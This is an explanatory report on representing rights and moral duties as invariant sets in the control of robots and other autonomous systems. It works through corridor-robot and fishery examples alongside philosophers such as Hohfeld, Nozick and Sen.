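# Encoding rights and moral obligations as invariance conditions in the control of autonomous systems

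## Rights, duties and sets that a system must not leave

Encoding rights as invariance conditions is an approach to controlling autonomous systems such as robots, vehicles and drones. An engineer represents a right, or the duty that goes with it, as a set of situations the machine may be in, and then looks for a controller that keeps the machine inside that set for as long as it runs. Mathematicians call a set invariant when a system that starts inside it never leaves. The approach combines older work in control theory on invariant sets with older work in moral and legal philosophy on what a right is and what it requires of other people.

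Most controllers pursue a goal by minimising a quantity such as time, energy or distance from a planned path. The usual alternative to an invariance condition is to add a term for people's interests to that quantity. A large enough saving elsewhere can then outweigh those interests, and many people think that rights cannot be outweighed in this way. No saving can outweigh an invariance condition, because the controller has failed if the machine leaves the set at all. However, the designer has to state exactly which situations respect the right and show that the machine is physically able to stay among them, and neither task is easy.

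### A robot in a corridor

A robot that cannot reverse drives along a corridor at $v$ metres per second towards a person who is standing still $d$ metres away. The robot can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s². The person has a claim that the robot not come within 0.5 m of them.

Control theory describes such a situation with a handful of objects. The *state* $x$ is the list of quantities that, with the control input, determines how the system evolves next. Here

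$$x = (d, v).$$

The gap alone would not do, because a parked robot 1 m away and a robot 1 m away moving at 2 m/s have very different next seconds. The *input* $u$ is whatever the controller chooses from moment to moment, in this case the acceleration, and it comes from a limited range:

$$u \in U = [-2, 2].$$

The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an input into a rate of change, which a dot denotes:

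$$\dot{x} = f(x, u), \qquad \text{here } \dot{d} = -v, \quad \dot{v} = u.$$

The gap shrinks at the robot's speed $v$, and the controller chooses the robot's acceleration. The robot cannot reverse, so $v$ never falls below zero, and when the robot is at rest the controller can only choose an acceleration of zero or more.

Last comes the *constraint set*, the states that somebody has declared acceptable, before anyone asks whether the system can stay among them. The usual way to write it is with a function $c$ that is non-negative on the acceptable states and negative everywhere else:

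$$C = \{x : c(x) \ge 0\}, \qquad \text{here } c(x) = d - 0.5.$$

So $C$ contains every state with a gap of at least 0.5 m, whatever the speed.

Because $C$ includes every state with $d$ at least 0.5 m, whatever the speed, it includes some from which no input can prevent a breach. Suppose $d = 1$ m and $v = 2$ m/s. A robot that can brake at most at 2 m/s² needs $v^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 1$ m to stop, but it has only 0.5 m before it breaches the claim. Even with the brakes fully on, it crosses the line after about 0.3 seconds, still moving at about 1.4 m/s, and stops after one second with the gap at zero, up against the person. Starting in $C$ therefore does not guarantee that the robot can stay in it.

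Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the same example with a wall instead of the person. Roboticists use the term "inevitable collision states" for states in which the robot has not yet touched anything but can no longer avoid a collision.

For a machine with mass, a duty not to come too close is largely a duty about how fast to go and when. At 2 m/s, the robot must start braking by $d = 1.5$ m to keep the gap from falling below 0.5 m. If it passes that point without braking, the breach becomes unavoidable a metre before it happens.

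### Invariance and viability

Suppose someone has fixed a controller, a rule $u = k(x)$ that picks an input in every state. The system then runs by itself, and a set $S$ is *forward invariant* if

$$x(0) \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe with respect to a set if and only if the set is forward invariant. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the set and the controller. The corridor's $C$ is not forward invariant under a controller that always brakes as hard as it can, as the example of the robot at 1 m and 2 m/s showed. The smaller set of states where the robot stands still at least 0.5 m away is forward invariant under the same controller, but it is useless because a robot confined to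 it never delivers anything.

A designer who has not yet chosen a controller asks a different question, whether any controller would do. A set $S$ is *controlled invariant* if

$$\text{for every } x(0) \in S \text{ there is an admissible } u(\cdot) \text{ with } x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

Here $u(\cdot)$ is a schedule of inputs over time, and "admissible" means that its values stay in $U$. The condition means that from any state in the set, some admissible schedule keeps the system in the set.

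The same idea applies to single states. Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025), in *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis*, call a state *viable* if some input schedule keeps the system within the constraints at all later times. The *viability kernel* collects all the viable states:

$$\mathrm{Viab}(C) = \{x \in C : \text{some admissible } u(\cdot) \text{ gives } x(t) \in C \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

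It is the largest part of $C$ from which some control keeps the system in $C$ for ever. The state with $d = 1$ and $v = 2$ is in $C$ and outside the kernel. Halve the speed and the picture changes: at 1 m/s the robot stops within 0.25 m, leaves a gap of 0.75 m, and so the state is viable. As Derajić notes, any controlled invariant set $S$ inside $C$ fits inside the kernel as well,

$$S \subseteq \mathrm{Viab}(C) \subseteq C,$$

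and in robot navigation the kernel is typically smaller than $C$. In the corridor one can find its edge with the stopping-distance formula. For machines with many state variables, finding it takes serious computation.

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the condition under which a system without a control input never leaves a set. Roughly, the motion must not point outwards anywhere on the set's boundary. Ames and colleagues report that others rediscovered his result several times, among them Bony and Brezis around 1970. Viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book of that name, extended the question to systems with a control input, and so from invariant sets to controlled invariant ones. In the 2000s researchers who wanted to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switching introduced "barrier certificates", functions that prove a system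 cannot reach a forbidden region. Control barrier functions, which give the controller a condition it can check at every instant, took their present form in the 2010s, with an influential 2017 paper by Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada. Engineers have since applied them to cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

### Claims and the duties that match them

The term "a right" ordinarily covers several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in the 1910s. The most important here is the *claim-right*, a right of one party that consists in a duty another party owes to it. If Ann has a claim against Ben that he stay off her land, then Ben has a duty to Ann to stay off it, and the two statements describe the same relation. A *liberty-right* is only the absence of a duty. Most everyday rights combine claims and liberties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert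 Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives the example of scratching your nose. You are at liberty to do so if you have no duty not to, and you have a claim to do so undisturbed only if other people have a duty not to interfere.

Claims are convenient for an engineer because they specify who has a duty and what it requires. The person in the corridor has a claim, so somebody has a duty to keep the robot at least 0.5 m away. Whether a robot can itself owe anything is a separate question that does not affect the argument so far. The duty can belong to whoever builds or operates the machine, and they can fulfil it through the controller. A claim's holder can usually waive it. In the encyclopedia's example, a boxer waives the right not to be punched in the nose by agreeing to the match. Someone who beckons the robot closer does something similar, which changes which states are acceptable even though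 the person has not moved.

*Negative rights* require others to refrain from doing something, while *positive rights* require others to provide something. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives its artificial agent one duty for each kind of right: not to push a person off a bridge, and to rescue someone who is in the water.

This distinction corresponds fairly closely to the one in computer science between safety and liveness properties, which grew out of Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on program correctness and which Ames and colleagues apply to control. A safety property requires that bad things never happen, and a liveness property requires that good things eventually happen. Invariance is a safety property, so "do not push" can be encoded as a set that the system never leaves, but "rescue" cannot, at least not directly. An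 agent that stands motionless on the bridge forever stays in the set of states in which it has pushed nobody, even though the person in the water drowns. A positive duty needs something more, such as a deadline, before it can be encoded as an invariance condition.

### Side constraints

Robert Nozick's account of negative rights, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), comes closest to the mathematics. Nozick distinguished two ways of caring about rights. The first, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", treats violations as bad events and tries to bring about as few of them as possible. The second, his own view, treats rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done", meaning limits on what an agent may do rather than goals it should promote. *Constraints on Action*, a University at Buffalo course page on his argument, contrasts the two views in these terms.

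The two views give different answers in a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop him only by killing B. If the aim is to minimise violations, A should kill B, because one killing is fewer than three. On Nozick's view, A may not kill B. W will then break the constraint three times, which is terrible, but W is responsible for those killings, and A can keep the constraint only by not killing B.

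Nozick's reason was that people are separate. I may accept a painful afternoon at the dentist to spare myself a worse month, because the pain and the benefit both fall within my life. No larger being exists whose life contains both B's loss and the others' gain, so in Nozick's view nothing justifies the trade. Essential Scholars (2022) adds that he thought the constraints protect each person's capacity to form a plan for their life and act on it. The encyclopedia finds the argument from separateness suggestive but well short of compelling. A utilitarian can hold, without believing in a social super-person, that it is rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers it, and that the trip to the dentist is a special case. That objection seems right insofar as the separateness of persons does not by itself establish a prohibition. But the opposite complaint, that it is paradoxical to forbid a killing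 that would prevent more killings, is weaker than it looks. It assumes two things Nozick denied, that killing is wrong because of its bad results and that those results add up across people.

Nozick was also less absolute than his reputation suggests. He left open whether rights hold even when respecting them would mean "catastrophic moral horror". In a chapter on risk, he suggested that people may cross some boundaries without consent if they compensate the person affected. Lawyers would say that a *liability rule* protects such a right, whereas a *property rule* protects a right that others may not override even if they pay. Later in the book, Nozick returned to the stricter view. A set that a machine must never leave matches only that view, so it misdescribes any right that others may infringe if they compensate the holder.

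### The moral set

Call the constraint set whose states respect every right and obligation under consideration the *moral set*. The phrase is a convenient label and carries no theory with it. If functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ express the separate claims and duties, each non-negative when the machine respects it, then

$$M = \{x : c_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The corridor has one claim, so the moral set $M$ consists of the states with $d \ge 0.5$. Like other constraint sets, $M$ can include states from which the system will soon leave it, such as that of the robot at 1 m and 2 m/s. A controller should therefore keep the system in a controlled invariant set inside $M$.

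The dynamics $f$ and the input range $U$ describe what the robot is physically able to do, while $M$ describes what it is morally permitted to do. The limit of 2 m/s² depends on the brakes and tyres, and the 0.5 m on what the person can demand. Better brakes therefore enlarge the viable part of $M$ but do not change $M$ itself.

Keeping a moral set invariant closely resembles obeying a side constraint. The robot must not leave the set, however valuable its task is. No state inside the set ranks above another, so a gap of 0.6 m from a person respects that person's claim as fully as a gap of 3 m, and the robot may use whichever suits its task. If distance from people were a goal, the robot would always have a reason to prefer 3 m to 0.6 m.

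Nozick's case has a corridor version. Suppose three other robots are about to crowd three other people, and this robot can block them only by passing within 0.3 m of the person in front of it. A controller that minimises the total number of breaches makes the pass, while one that keeps this robot's own gap at 0.5 m or more does not. Invariance supplies the form of a side constraint, but the designer supplies its content by choosing the set. If the designer combines everyone's gaps into a single state and accepts all states with at most one breach in total, the same mathematics will enforce something much nearer to a utilitarianism of rights.

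A close relative of the moral set shows what happens when the form is missing. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, define a "conscience-feasible set" of state–action pairs that satisfy every norm in force, with the same convention that non-negative means satisfied. They then enforce it with a price. Their module takes the action the machine was going to perform, $u_{\text{base}}$, and picks the $u$ that minimises

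$$(u - u_{\text{base}})^2 + \eta \cdot (\text{weighted size of the violations}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Put the corridor robot at $d = 1.5$ m and $v = 2$ m/s, where only full braking ($u = -2$) will do, and measure the violation by how far $u$ lies above $-2$, with a weight of one. If the robot was going to coast ($u_{\text{base}} = 0$), a strength of $\eta = 4$ is just enough and the module brakes fully. If the robot was going to accelerate hard ($u_{\text{base}} = 2$), the same strength yields $u = 0$. The robot coasts, and half a second later it is inside the person's half metre. Holding the line now takes $\eta = 8$. How firmly the claim binds depends on how hard the task pushes against it, which is just what a side constraint is supposed to rule out. Batzorig and colleagues choose graded correction deliberately, to accommodate norms such as fairness and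 social acceptability that resist hard specification, and for those it may well be the better tool. For the claim in the corridor it is the wrong shape.

Machines fit Nozick's picture badly in one respect. Pomona College course notes on Nozick discuss a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. According to the notes, he faces no dilemma, because he may not kill and nothing requires him to save the others. A person can generally satisfy all constraints that only forbid actions by doing nothing. For a moving robot, however, doing nothing means setting $u = 0$, and at 2 m/s that carries it into a person in its path. To avoid the collision it must brake fully, and from some states even that fails. Someone therefore has to determine in advance whether a machine with momentum can keep a purely negative duty.

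An earlier proposal, *Meaningful human control (2021)*, asks designers to specify a "moral ODD" and to keep an AI agent within it. An ODD, or operational design domain, is the range of conditions for which engineers have designed a system. The proposal compares this restriction with flight envelope protection, which stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft outside its operating limits. It also says that moral constraints are arguably the hardest to enforce, and that the edges of the domain are likely to stay blurred because people disagree about morals and much of what matters morally is hard to measure. The set $M$, by contrast, has an exact boundary that includes a gap of 0.50 m and excludes one of 0.49 m, which is more precise than any claim a person standing in a corridor has.

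## Turning a right into a set of permitted states

The one-line corridor duty, $d \ge 0.5$, contains several moral decisions. It defines the right in terms of position, holds the robot responsible for the gap no matter who closes it, and sets the correct distance at half a metre. A designer could reasonably have made each of these decisions differently.

### States, actions or histories

A set of permitted states works for duties that depend only on the robot's state, such as keeping its distance or staying off a lawn. Other duties concern its actions. Suppose people in the corridor have a claim that the robot not sound its horn within 2 m of them. A robot parked 1 m away is in state $(d, v) = (1, 0)$ whether or not it sounds its horn, so the state alone doesn't determine whether it breaches the claim. The designer then needs a set of permitted state–action pairs, or equivalently a set $U(x)$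 of permitted inputs for each state $x$.

*The geometry of moral decision making* (Friedrich, 2025) builds on this version. Its "ought set" contains the actions that a moral code allows in a given situation. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the code can be written as a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, where one marks an allowed action and zero a forbidden one. An agent that maximises utility chooses from the entire row, while an agent that follows the code chooses only among the actions marked one, even when an action marked zero has the highest utility. If the agent following the code chooses at random, it must give every action marked zero a probability of zero.

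Here is such a table for the corridor robot at 2 m/s, if it picks a new input every tenth of a second and the person stands still:

| Gap | Brake fully | Coast | Accelerate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.75 m | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 m | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot accelerates when the gap is 1.75 m, a tenth of a second later it is moving at 2.2 m/s and the gap is 1.54 m. At that speed it needs a gap of 1.71 m to stop half a metre short of the person, so the entry is zero.

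A machine can look up a row like this very quickly, but the zeros mix the person's claim with the limits of the robot's brakes. The people who decide what the person can demand would then have to know about brakes too. A set of states keeps the claim and the limits separate. The choice between acts and states is less fundamental than it looks, because a designer can usually turn an act into part of the state. For example, adding a variable for whether the horn is sounding makes the horn rule a rule about states.

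Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defined ethical behaviour by sets of permissible actions in 2007, in work for the US Army on armed robots. He described a robot's behaviour as a mapping from what it perceives to how it responds. A lethal response is permitted only if it satisfies the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and some rule or order also requires the use of force. His "ethical governor" checks each lethal response before the robot carries it out and suppresses any that is not permitted. Arkin's robot always has a permitted response, because it can hold its fire. The corridor robot may have none. At 2 m/s and a gap of 1.4 m, all three entries in its row would be zero.

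Some duties depend on the past. Suppose two robots are each at rest 0.3 m from a person, one because the person beckoned and the other uninvited. Both have the same gap $d$ and speed $v$, so no rule about $d$ and $v$ alone can allow one and forbid the other. The most general remedy is to define the permitted set over *trajectories*, meaning entire histories of states, and to allow only the histories in which an invitation came before the approach. This is strictly more general than permitting a set of states, which amounts to allowing the histories that never leave that set. The drawback is that a controller has to act when most of the history is still to come.

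Usually the controller does not need the whole history, only a summary of the part that matters. For consent the summary can be a single variable $q$, a flag that equals 1 while the person's invitation stands and 0 otherwise. The state becomes $(d, v, q)$, and the constraint becomes

$$c(x) = d - 0.5 + 0.3\,q \ge 0.$$

The robot must stay at least 0.5 m away, or at least 0.2 m away if it has consent. The two robots at 0.3 m now have different states, and only the one with consent is in the permitted set.

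With the flag, the robot can breach the constraint without anything in the corridor moving, which could not happen with the gap alone. Suppose the invited robot is at 0.3 m and the person withdraws the invitation. The flag drops to 0 and $c$ falls from 0.1 to −0.2. A robot that cannot reverse cannot correct this. The designer could have the robot decline invitations if it could not back away after a withdrawal, or add a duty specifying how it must repair the breach.

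Promises work much the same way. Suppose the robot's screen shows "I will wait until you have gone by". A flag $p$ switches to 1 and stays there until the person has passed, and while it is 1 the only permitted speed is zero. If the robot makes this promise while moving at 2 m/s, it breaks the promise at once, because it takes a second to stop. So the permitted set must also restrict when the robot can make a promise. Promises to do something by a certain time also need a clock.

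### Whose conduct the set governs

So far the person has stood still. If they instead walk towards the robot at speed $w$, then $\dot{d} = -(v + w)$. The robot's best response is to stop, but the gap still shrinks at speed $w$. Someone who starts 1 m away and walks at 1 m/s reaches the 0.5 m limit in half a second. No controller can keep $d \ge 0.5$ if the person keeps approaching. A robot that could reverse could keep its distance only until it reached a wall.

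Hardly anyone would say that the robot had violated a right here. The person's claim was that the robot not come within 0.5 m of them, and it was the person who did the coming. A better statement of the duty is "the gap is at least 0.5 m, or the robot is still":

$$c(x) = \max(d - 0.5,\; -v) \ge 0.$$

The larger of two numbers is non-negative if either of them is. Because $v$ never falls below zero, $-v$ is non-negative only when the robot is at rest. If the robot could reverse, the same formula would also let it back away. A person can now walk right up to a robot at rest without taking it out of the permitted set. The wording also helps when a person withdraws consent, at least if the robot is already at rest. A robot moving at 0.4 m/s would still need a fifth of a second to stop.

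The robot must be at rest by the time the gap reaches half a metre, so the designer has to assume a walking speed for people. If both parties move at 1 m/s, the robot covers 0.25 m in the half second it needs to stop, and the person covers 0.5 m. The robot therefore has to start braking at a gap of 1.25 m, compared with 0.75 m for a person standing still. The new wording also has the awkward side effect that anyone who stands 0.3 m in front of the robot can keep it there for as long as they like.

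In philosophical terms, the duty has changed from agent-neutral to agent-relative. "Gaps should be at least 0.5 m" gives every agent the same aim, whereas "this robot must not close the gap" gives one robot a duty about its own movements, and another robot has a different duty about its own. The side constraints of the previous section are agent-relative in this sense.

Restating a duty until the machine can keep it is open to abuse. Sen (2004), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, argues that a right nobody can realise at present is still a right if political or institutional change could bring it about. People's duties then include working for that change. In the corridor the restatement seems fair, because the person's claim was against the robot from the start. But if the corridor is so narrow that people are constantly squeezed against parked robots, their interest in having some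 space is as strong as before. The building's owner may then owe them a wider corridor, even though every robot stays in its permitted set.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, also opposes the agent-relative reading itself. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, finds an "internal tension" in Nozick's constraints, because they treat freedom from interference as important but require nothing of a bystander who could stop an interference. This omission is serious wherever some people break the rules, and Sen notes that some do nearly everywhere. When judging an action's consequences, he would count the fulfilment of rights as good and their violation as bad. He calls rights treated this way *goal rights*. Gotoh, in *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, describes the resulting system as weighing rights and social goals against each other. The weights may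 vary with people's interests and institutions, provided the weights meet ethical criteria fixed at an earlier stage.

Suppose somebody shoves a loaded trolley at the person in the corridor, and the robot can stop the trolley only by driving into the gap, 0.3 m from the person. Under the restated duty, the robot must stay out. On Sen's view it may well have reason to go in, because its small breach prevents a much worse one. Most people would probably want it to go in, and the person in the corridor would surely consent if there were time to ask. That makes the case easier for Sen than one where the robot had to crowd one person to protect another.

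In his 2004 article, Sen distinguishes the obligations that the right not to be tortured places on a would-be torturer and on everyone else. The would-be torturer has what Kant called a perfect obligation, which specifies exactly what to do, namely to refrain. Everyone else has an imperfect obligation to consider how torture could be prevented and what they can reasonably do about it. A perfect obligation translates well into a set of states or actions, but an imperfect one does not, because "consider what you can reasonably do" does not define a boundary that a state could cross.

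A designer might compromise by having the robot count its own breaches as, say, three times as bad as those of others. Sen explored moralities of this kind, which give different agents different rankings of the same outcomes, in "Rights and Agency" (1982). He compared moral evaluation to the view of Mount Everest, which can be beautiful from the south and not from the east without contradiction. Regan (1983) replies in *Against Evaluator Relativity* that the view differs because different light reaches the eye in the two places. When a father and a neighbour differ in judging the broken leg of the father's son, they are judging the same leg, and no difference in "moral light" explains how both could be right. Regan adds that such a theory has trouble explaining right action by good consequences. On one reading, Jones has to say that Smith acted rightly yet produced a worse result, so Jones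 cannot appeal to the result to explain why Smith was right.

Regan's objection to the theory is strong, but an engineer could use the weights without believing that they explain anything. A more practical problem is that, with a factor of three, the robot will crowd one person to prevent equal breaches against four others. Any finite factor allows the claim to be outweighed, as the penalty terms of the previous section did.

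### Where the threshold comes from

Nothing so far justifies the figure of 0.5 m. One way to justify a threshold starts from another of Sen's complaints about negative rights, which is that people can respect all of them while others starve. Sen points out in his 1987 lecture that many major famines happened when there was no shortage of food. Landless labourers, herders and fishermen could no longer afford it, and they died without anyone having to violate their property or interfere with their trade. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum concluded that a theory of rights should look at what people are actually able to do and be, a view called the *capability approach*.

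In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn the capability approach into a formal model for judging AI systems. A *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as reading books, being well fed or having company. A vector $b$ lists the functionings that make up one way of living. What a person can attain depends on their resources, their own characteristics and the society around them. For example, an older woman who wants to read needs eyesight and literacy, but also a library and a way to get there. The set $Q$ contains all the vectors she could attain by using what she has in different ways.

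A function $r$ then rates each way of living by the access it gives to the basic capabilities. Nussbaum's list has ten of these, among them life, bodily health and affiliation with other people. A *threshold vector* $\theta$ gives the minimum acceptable level of each. The ways of living that she can attain and that reach every minimum form the set

$$Q^* = \{\, b \in Q : r_k(b) \ge \theta_k \text{ for every capability } k \,\}.$$

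London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a nonempty $Q^*$. Their first condition on a morally permissible interaction is that it must not empty $Q^*$.

A care home resident, for example, might have two capabilities, each rated from 0 to 10 with a minimum of 4. The ratings are invented for illustration.

| Way of spending her days | Health | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in her room | 7 | 2 |
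| Walking along the corridor to the common room | 6 | 6 |
| Going out to see friends across town | 3 | 8 |

Only the walk to the common room reaches both minimums. If delivery robots make the corridor so unpleasant that she no longer dares to use it, $Q^*$ is empty and the condition fails, because no way of living still open to her provides enough of both. Checking each capability separately would miss this, since she could still reach 7 for health or 8 for company.

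This condition can take the same form as the other constraints in this report. For each way of living, find the capability with the smallest margin above its minimum, and then take the way of living for which that smallest margin is largest:

$$g(Q) = \max_{b \in Q}\, \min_k \big( r_k(b) - \theta_k \big) \ge 0.$$

With the corridor in use, the three smallest margins are −2, 2 and −1, so $g = 2$. Without it, $g = -1$. On this account, the half metre is derived from how residents respond to the robots. If residents stop using the corridor when robots pass at 0.3 m but keep using it when robots pass at 0.5 m, then 0.5 m is the distance that keeps $g$ from going negative. The minimum of 4 still needs a justification, and who may set such numbers is a political question for later.

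The condition concerns what the resident could do, and she need not do it. If she prefers to go out every day at the expense of her health, nobody has wronged her as long as the common room was open to her. London and Heidari give the example of someone who works longer hours than they need to because they find the work fulfilling. Her choice would breach a constraint on her actual health and company, and a machine that enforced such a constraint would end up restricting how she lives.

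London and Heidari say that their condition is necessary but not sufficient for an interaction to be permissible, since a system could meet it by leaving a person one adequate way of living while removing nearly everything they care about. So they add a second necessary condition, based on the person's own considered values. For each way of living that the person has reason to rank as best, the interaction must leave one available that serves all of their goals at least as well. If the resident's great pleasure is painting at the corridor window, robots that drive her away from it violate this condition even if she can still reach the common room.

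The model also does little for people who are already below the minimum. If $Q^*$ is empty before the machine arrives, the machine cannot empty it, and London and Heidari add only that the machine should not worsen the person's access to the basic capabilities. An invariance condition has the same gap, because it applies to systems that start inside the set. London and Heidari also restrict the model to a person's options at the time of the interaction. They mean it as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, and state that it is not intended for automating compliance with their criteria, which they expect to raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. The function $g$ above therefore goes beyond the use they intend.

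Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, manage without a numerical threshold. Their unit is the *action plan*, an action together with the reasons an agent takes to justify it. Let agent $a$ plan to do $\alpha$ for reasons $R$, and agent $b$ plan to do $\beta$ for reasons $S$. Agent $a$'s plan is consistent with $b$'s if

$$\Diamond_a P(\alpha \wedge \beta) \;\vee\; \Diamond_a \neg P(R \wedge S).$$

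Here $P$ means "it is physically possible that", $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that", and $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". In words, $a$ can rationally believe either that both actions could happen together or that the two sets of reasons could never apply together. The autonomy principle forbids an agent to adopt a plan that it must regard as inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan, unless the other agent gives informed consent.

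Their example is a man who plans to cross the road to a bus stop if no cars are coming. He steps out without noticing a car, and a bystander drags him back. She uses force, and their actions are incompatible, but their plans are not. His plan applied only if there were no cars, and hers only if there was one, so she has not violated his autonomy. Informed consent works the same way, because a person who gives it has included the possibility of interference in their plan. In the corridor, the consent flag records that the person has done this.

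Under this principle, the robot's distance depends on what people plan to do. A wheelchair user who intends to turn round may need half a metre of free space, and a robot parked 0.3 m away makes the turn impossible. Someone who is only waiting for a lift can keep waiting with the robot at 0.3 m, however unpleasant they find it, and so has no complaint under the principle. That seems too permissive. The principle also depends on what is possible, regardless of how likely it is. In another case that Kim and colleagues discuss, a driver must decide whether to brake for a pedestrian when another car is following closely. They conclude that braking respects the other driver's autonomy because a crash is not certain, even if avoiding one is improbable. Braking is surely right in this case, but the same argument would apply if the crash were almost certain and the car behind were full of children.

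A more ambitious approach is to look for a boundary that already exists in the world. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to define what belongs to a living system, such as a cell, a person or a country. He divides the world into the system's interior $V$, its environment $E$ and a boundary between them. The boundary has an active part $A$, which the interior mainly controls, and a passive part $P$, which the environment mainly controls. For a person, these would roughly be the muscles and the senses. The boundary must approximately separate the interior from the environment, so that each influences the other only through it, and the system must make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

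Critch measures how far the separation fails on the way in by the *infiltration*, which at each step is

$$I\big( (V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) ;\, E_t \;\big|\; V_t, A_t, P_t \big).$$

This is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much the environment reveals about the system's next state and actions, beyond what the system's present interior and boundary already reveal. It is zero if the outside world affects the person only through their senses. An upper limit on infiltration would define a permitted set without requiring a list of rights. Critch also conjectures, and labels this as speculation, that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm among many kinds of living systems, because they can agree on where a boundary lies more easily than on most other preferences.

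Crossing a boundary does not always violate it, because there can be consent, even between organisms without language. Two single-celled organisms may open their membranes to exchange DNA, and Critch counts this as respectful if each one's own decision-making process led it to open up.

Under this definition, a robot in the corridor that stops 0.3 m from someone affects them only through their eyes and ears, so its infiltration is zero, just as it would be at 3 m. A lie also enters through the ears, so a machine could deceive people with zero infiltration. The measure therefore fits rights against bodily invasion much better than rights to space or to the truth. It would also be hard to compute, because Critch's variables describe the world in full detail, which no sensor comes close to capturing.

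### What the set leaves out

Two robots may drive the same path at the same speeds and pass a person at 0.6 m. One is delivering the post, while the other's operator has sent it up and down the corridor to frighten the person into moving out. Their states, inputs and trajectories are identical, so no set of permitted states, inputs or trajectories can distinguish harassment from delivery. The designer could add the robot's current goal to the state, as with consent. This works if the goal is a readable entry in a planner. It works less well when a trained neural network computes the inputs, and it does not work at all when only the operator knows the intention.

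Kim and colleagues use the example of an ambulance to show that reasons cause a similar problem. The driver plans to use the siren and lights whenever they shorten the trip. If every ambulance driver did this, other drivers would probably start to ignore sirens, which would then no longer shorten any trip. The plan is unethical because the reason for it would no longer hold if everybody adopted it. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies plausibly passes the same test. On the way to a heart attack, drivers following either plan would do exactly the same thing, although only the second plan is acceptable.

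A designer can add a variable for whether there is an emergency and permit the siren only when there is one. The set of permitted states then requires that a good reason exist, but not that anyone act for that reason. For most machines that is probably enough. The patient does not care why the siren was on, and other drivers only need to be able to trust that a siren means an emergency. It is not enough when the reason for an act is part of what makes it wrong. For example, refusing someone a job because of their race wrongs them even if they also lacked the qualifications.

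The restated duty keeps a crude distinction between doing harm and allowing it, because it treats a moving robot as closing the gap and a still robot as only letting it close. A single state may not show which happened. A robot at rest 0.3 m from a person may have rolled up to them, or they may have walked up to it. Checking the robot's path distinguishes the two cases, because a robot that rolled up was moving inside the half metre on the way and so left the permitted set. Even a check of the whole path would miss harm caused by staying still, as when a robot halts in a doorway during a fire alarm and traps everyone behind it. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a decision not to brake as an action plan like any other, but their principle therefore gives no special weight to the difference between running someone over and failing to save them.

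The consent flag records that a waiver exists but omits nearly everything that makes it valid. A nurse may beckon the robot closer because her manager told her to, or because she hasn't noticed that it is carrying boiling water. She may want it close only while she lifts a tray off it. London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values from the preferences they act on in the moment, and a gesture is evidence mainly of those preferences.

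London and Heidari also state when someone may override such a preference. Two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one of them, distracted, steps onto a downtown train although he wants to go uptown. The other pulls him off. London and Heidari call this justified paternalism because she knows what he would choose if he were paying attention, he is ignorant of a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is proportionate to what is at stake, whereas injuring him would not be. A designer could add variables for a waiver's purpose and when it expires, but nobody knows how to build a sensor that detects what the nurse would want if she had noticed the boiling water.

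## Testing whether the set can be kept

When a designer writes a right as a set of permitted states, the right can be honoured only from the states in that set's viability kernel. These are the states from which some choice of inputs keeps the system inside the set for ever.

### A stock that people share

Suppose a community fishes from a stock of $x$ tonnes. Each year its members harvest $u$ tonnes, and what they leave grows by a fifth before the next year:

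$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,(x_t - u_t).$$

Future users have a claim to a stock of at least 50 tonnes. Present users have a claim to a harvest of at least 10 tonnes a year. The claim to a harvest concerns an action, so the permitted set consists of state–action pairs:

$$D = \{(x, u) : x \ge 50,\; u \ge 10\}.$$

Fisheries research often uses floors of these two kinds. *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model* (Béné, Doyen and Gabay, 2001) used the viability kernel to study a fishery under economic and biological constraints. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2018) set minimum stocks and minimum catches for the hake and anchovy off Peru.

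With a stock of 55 tonnes, both claims are satisfied today. Present users take 10 tonnes and leave 45, which grow to 54. If they keep taking 10 each year, the stock falls to 54, 52.8, 51.4 and then 49.6, which is below the floor, in the fourth year. Taking more would breach the floor sooner, and taking less would violate the present users' claim. So a violation is already unavoidable at 55, although nobody has yet violated either claim.

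A stock of 60 tonnes exactly replaces a harvest of 10, since solving $x = 1.2(x - 10)$ gives $x = 60$. Users can take 10 tonnes a year forever from any stock of 60 or more, so the kernel consists of these stocks. Below 60, the shortfall from 60 grows by a fifth each year. A stock that starts at 59 takes thirteen years to drop below 50.

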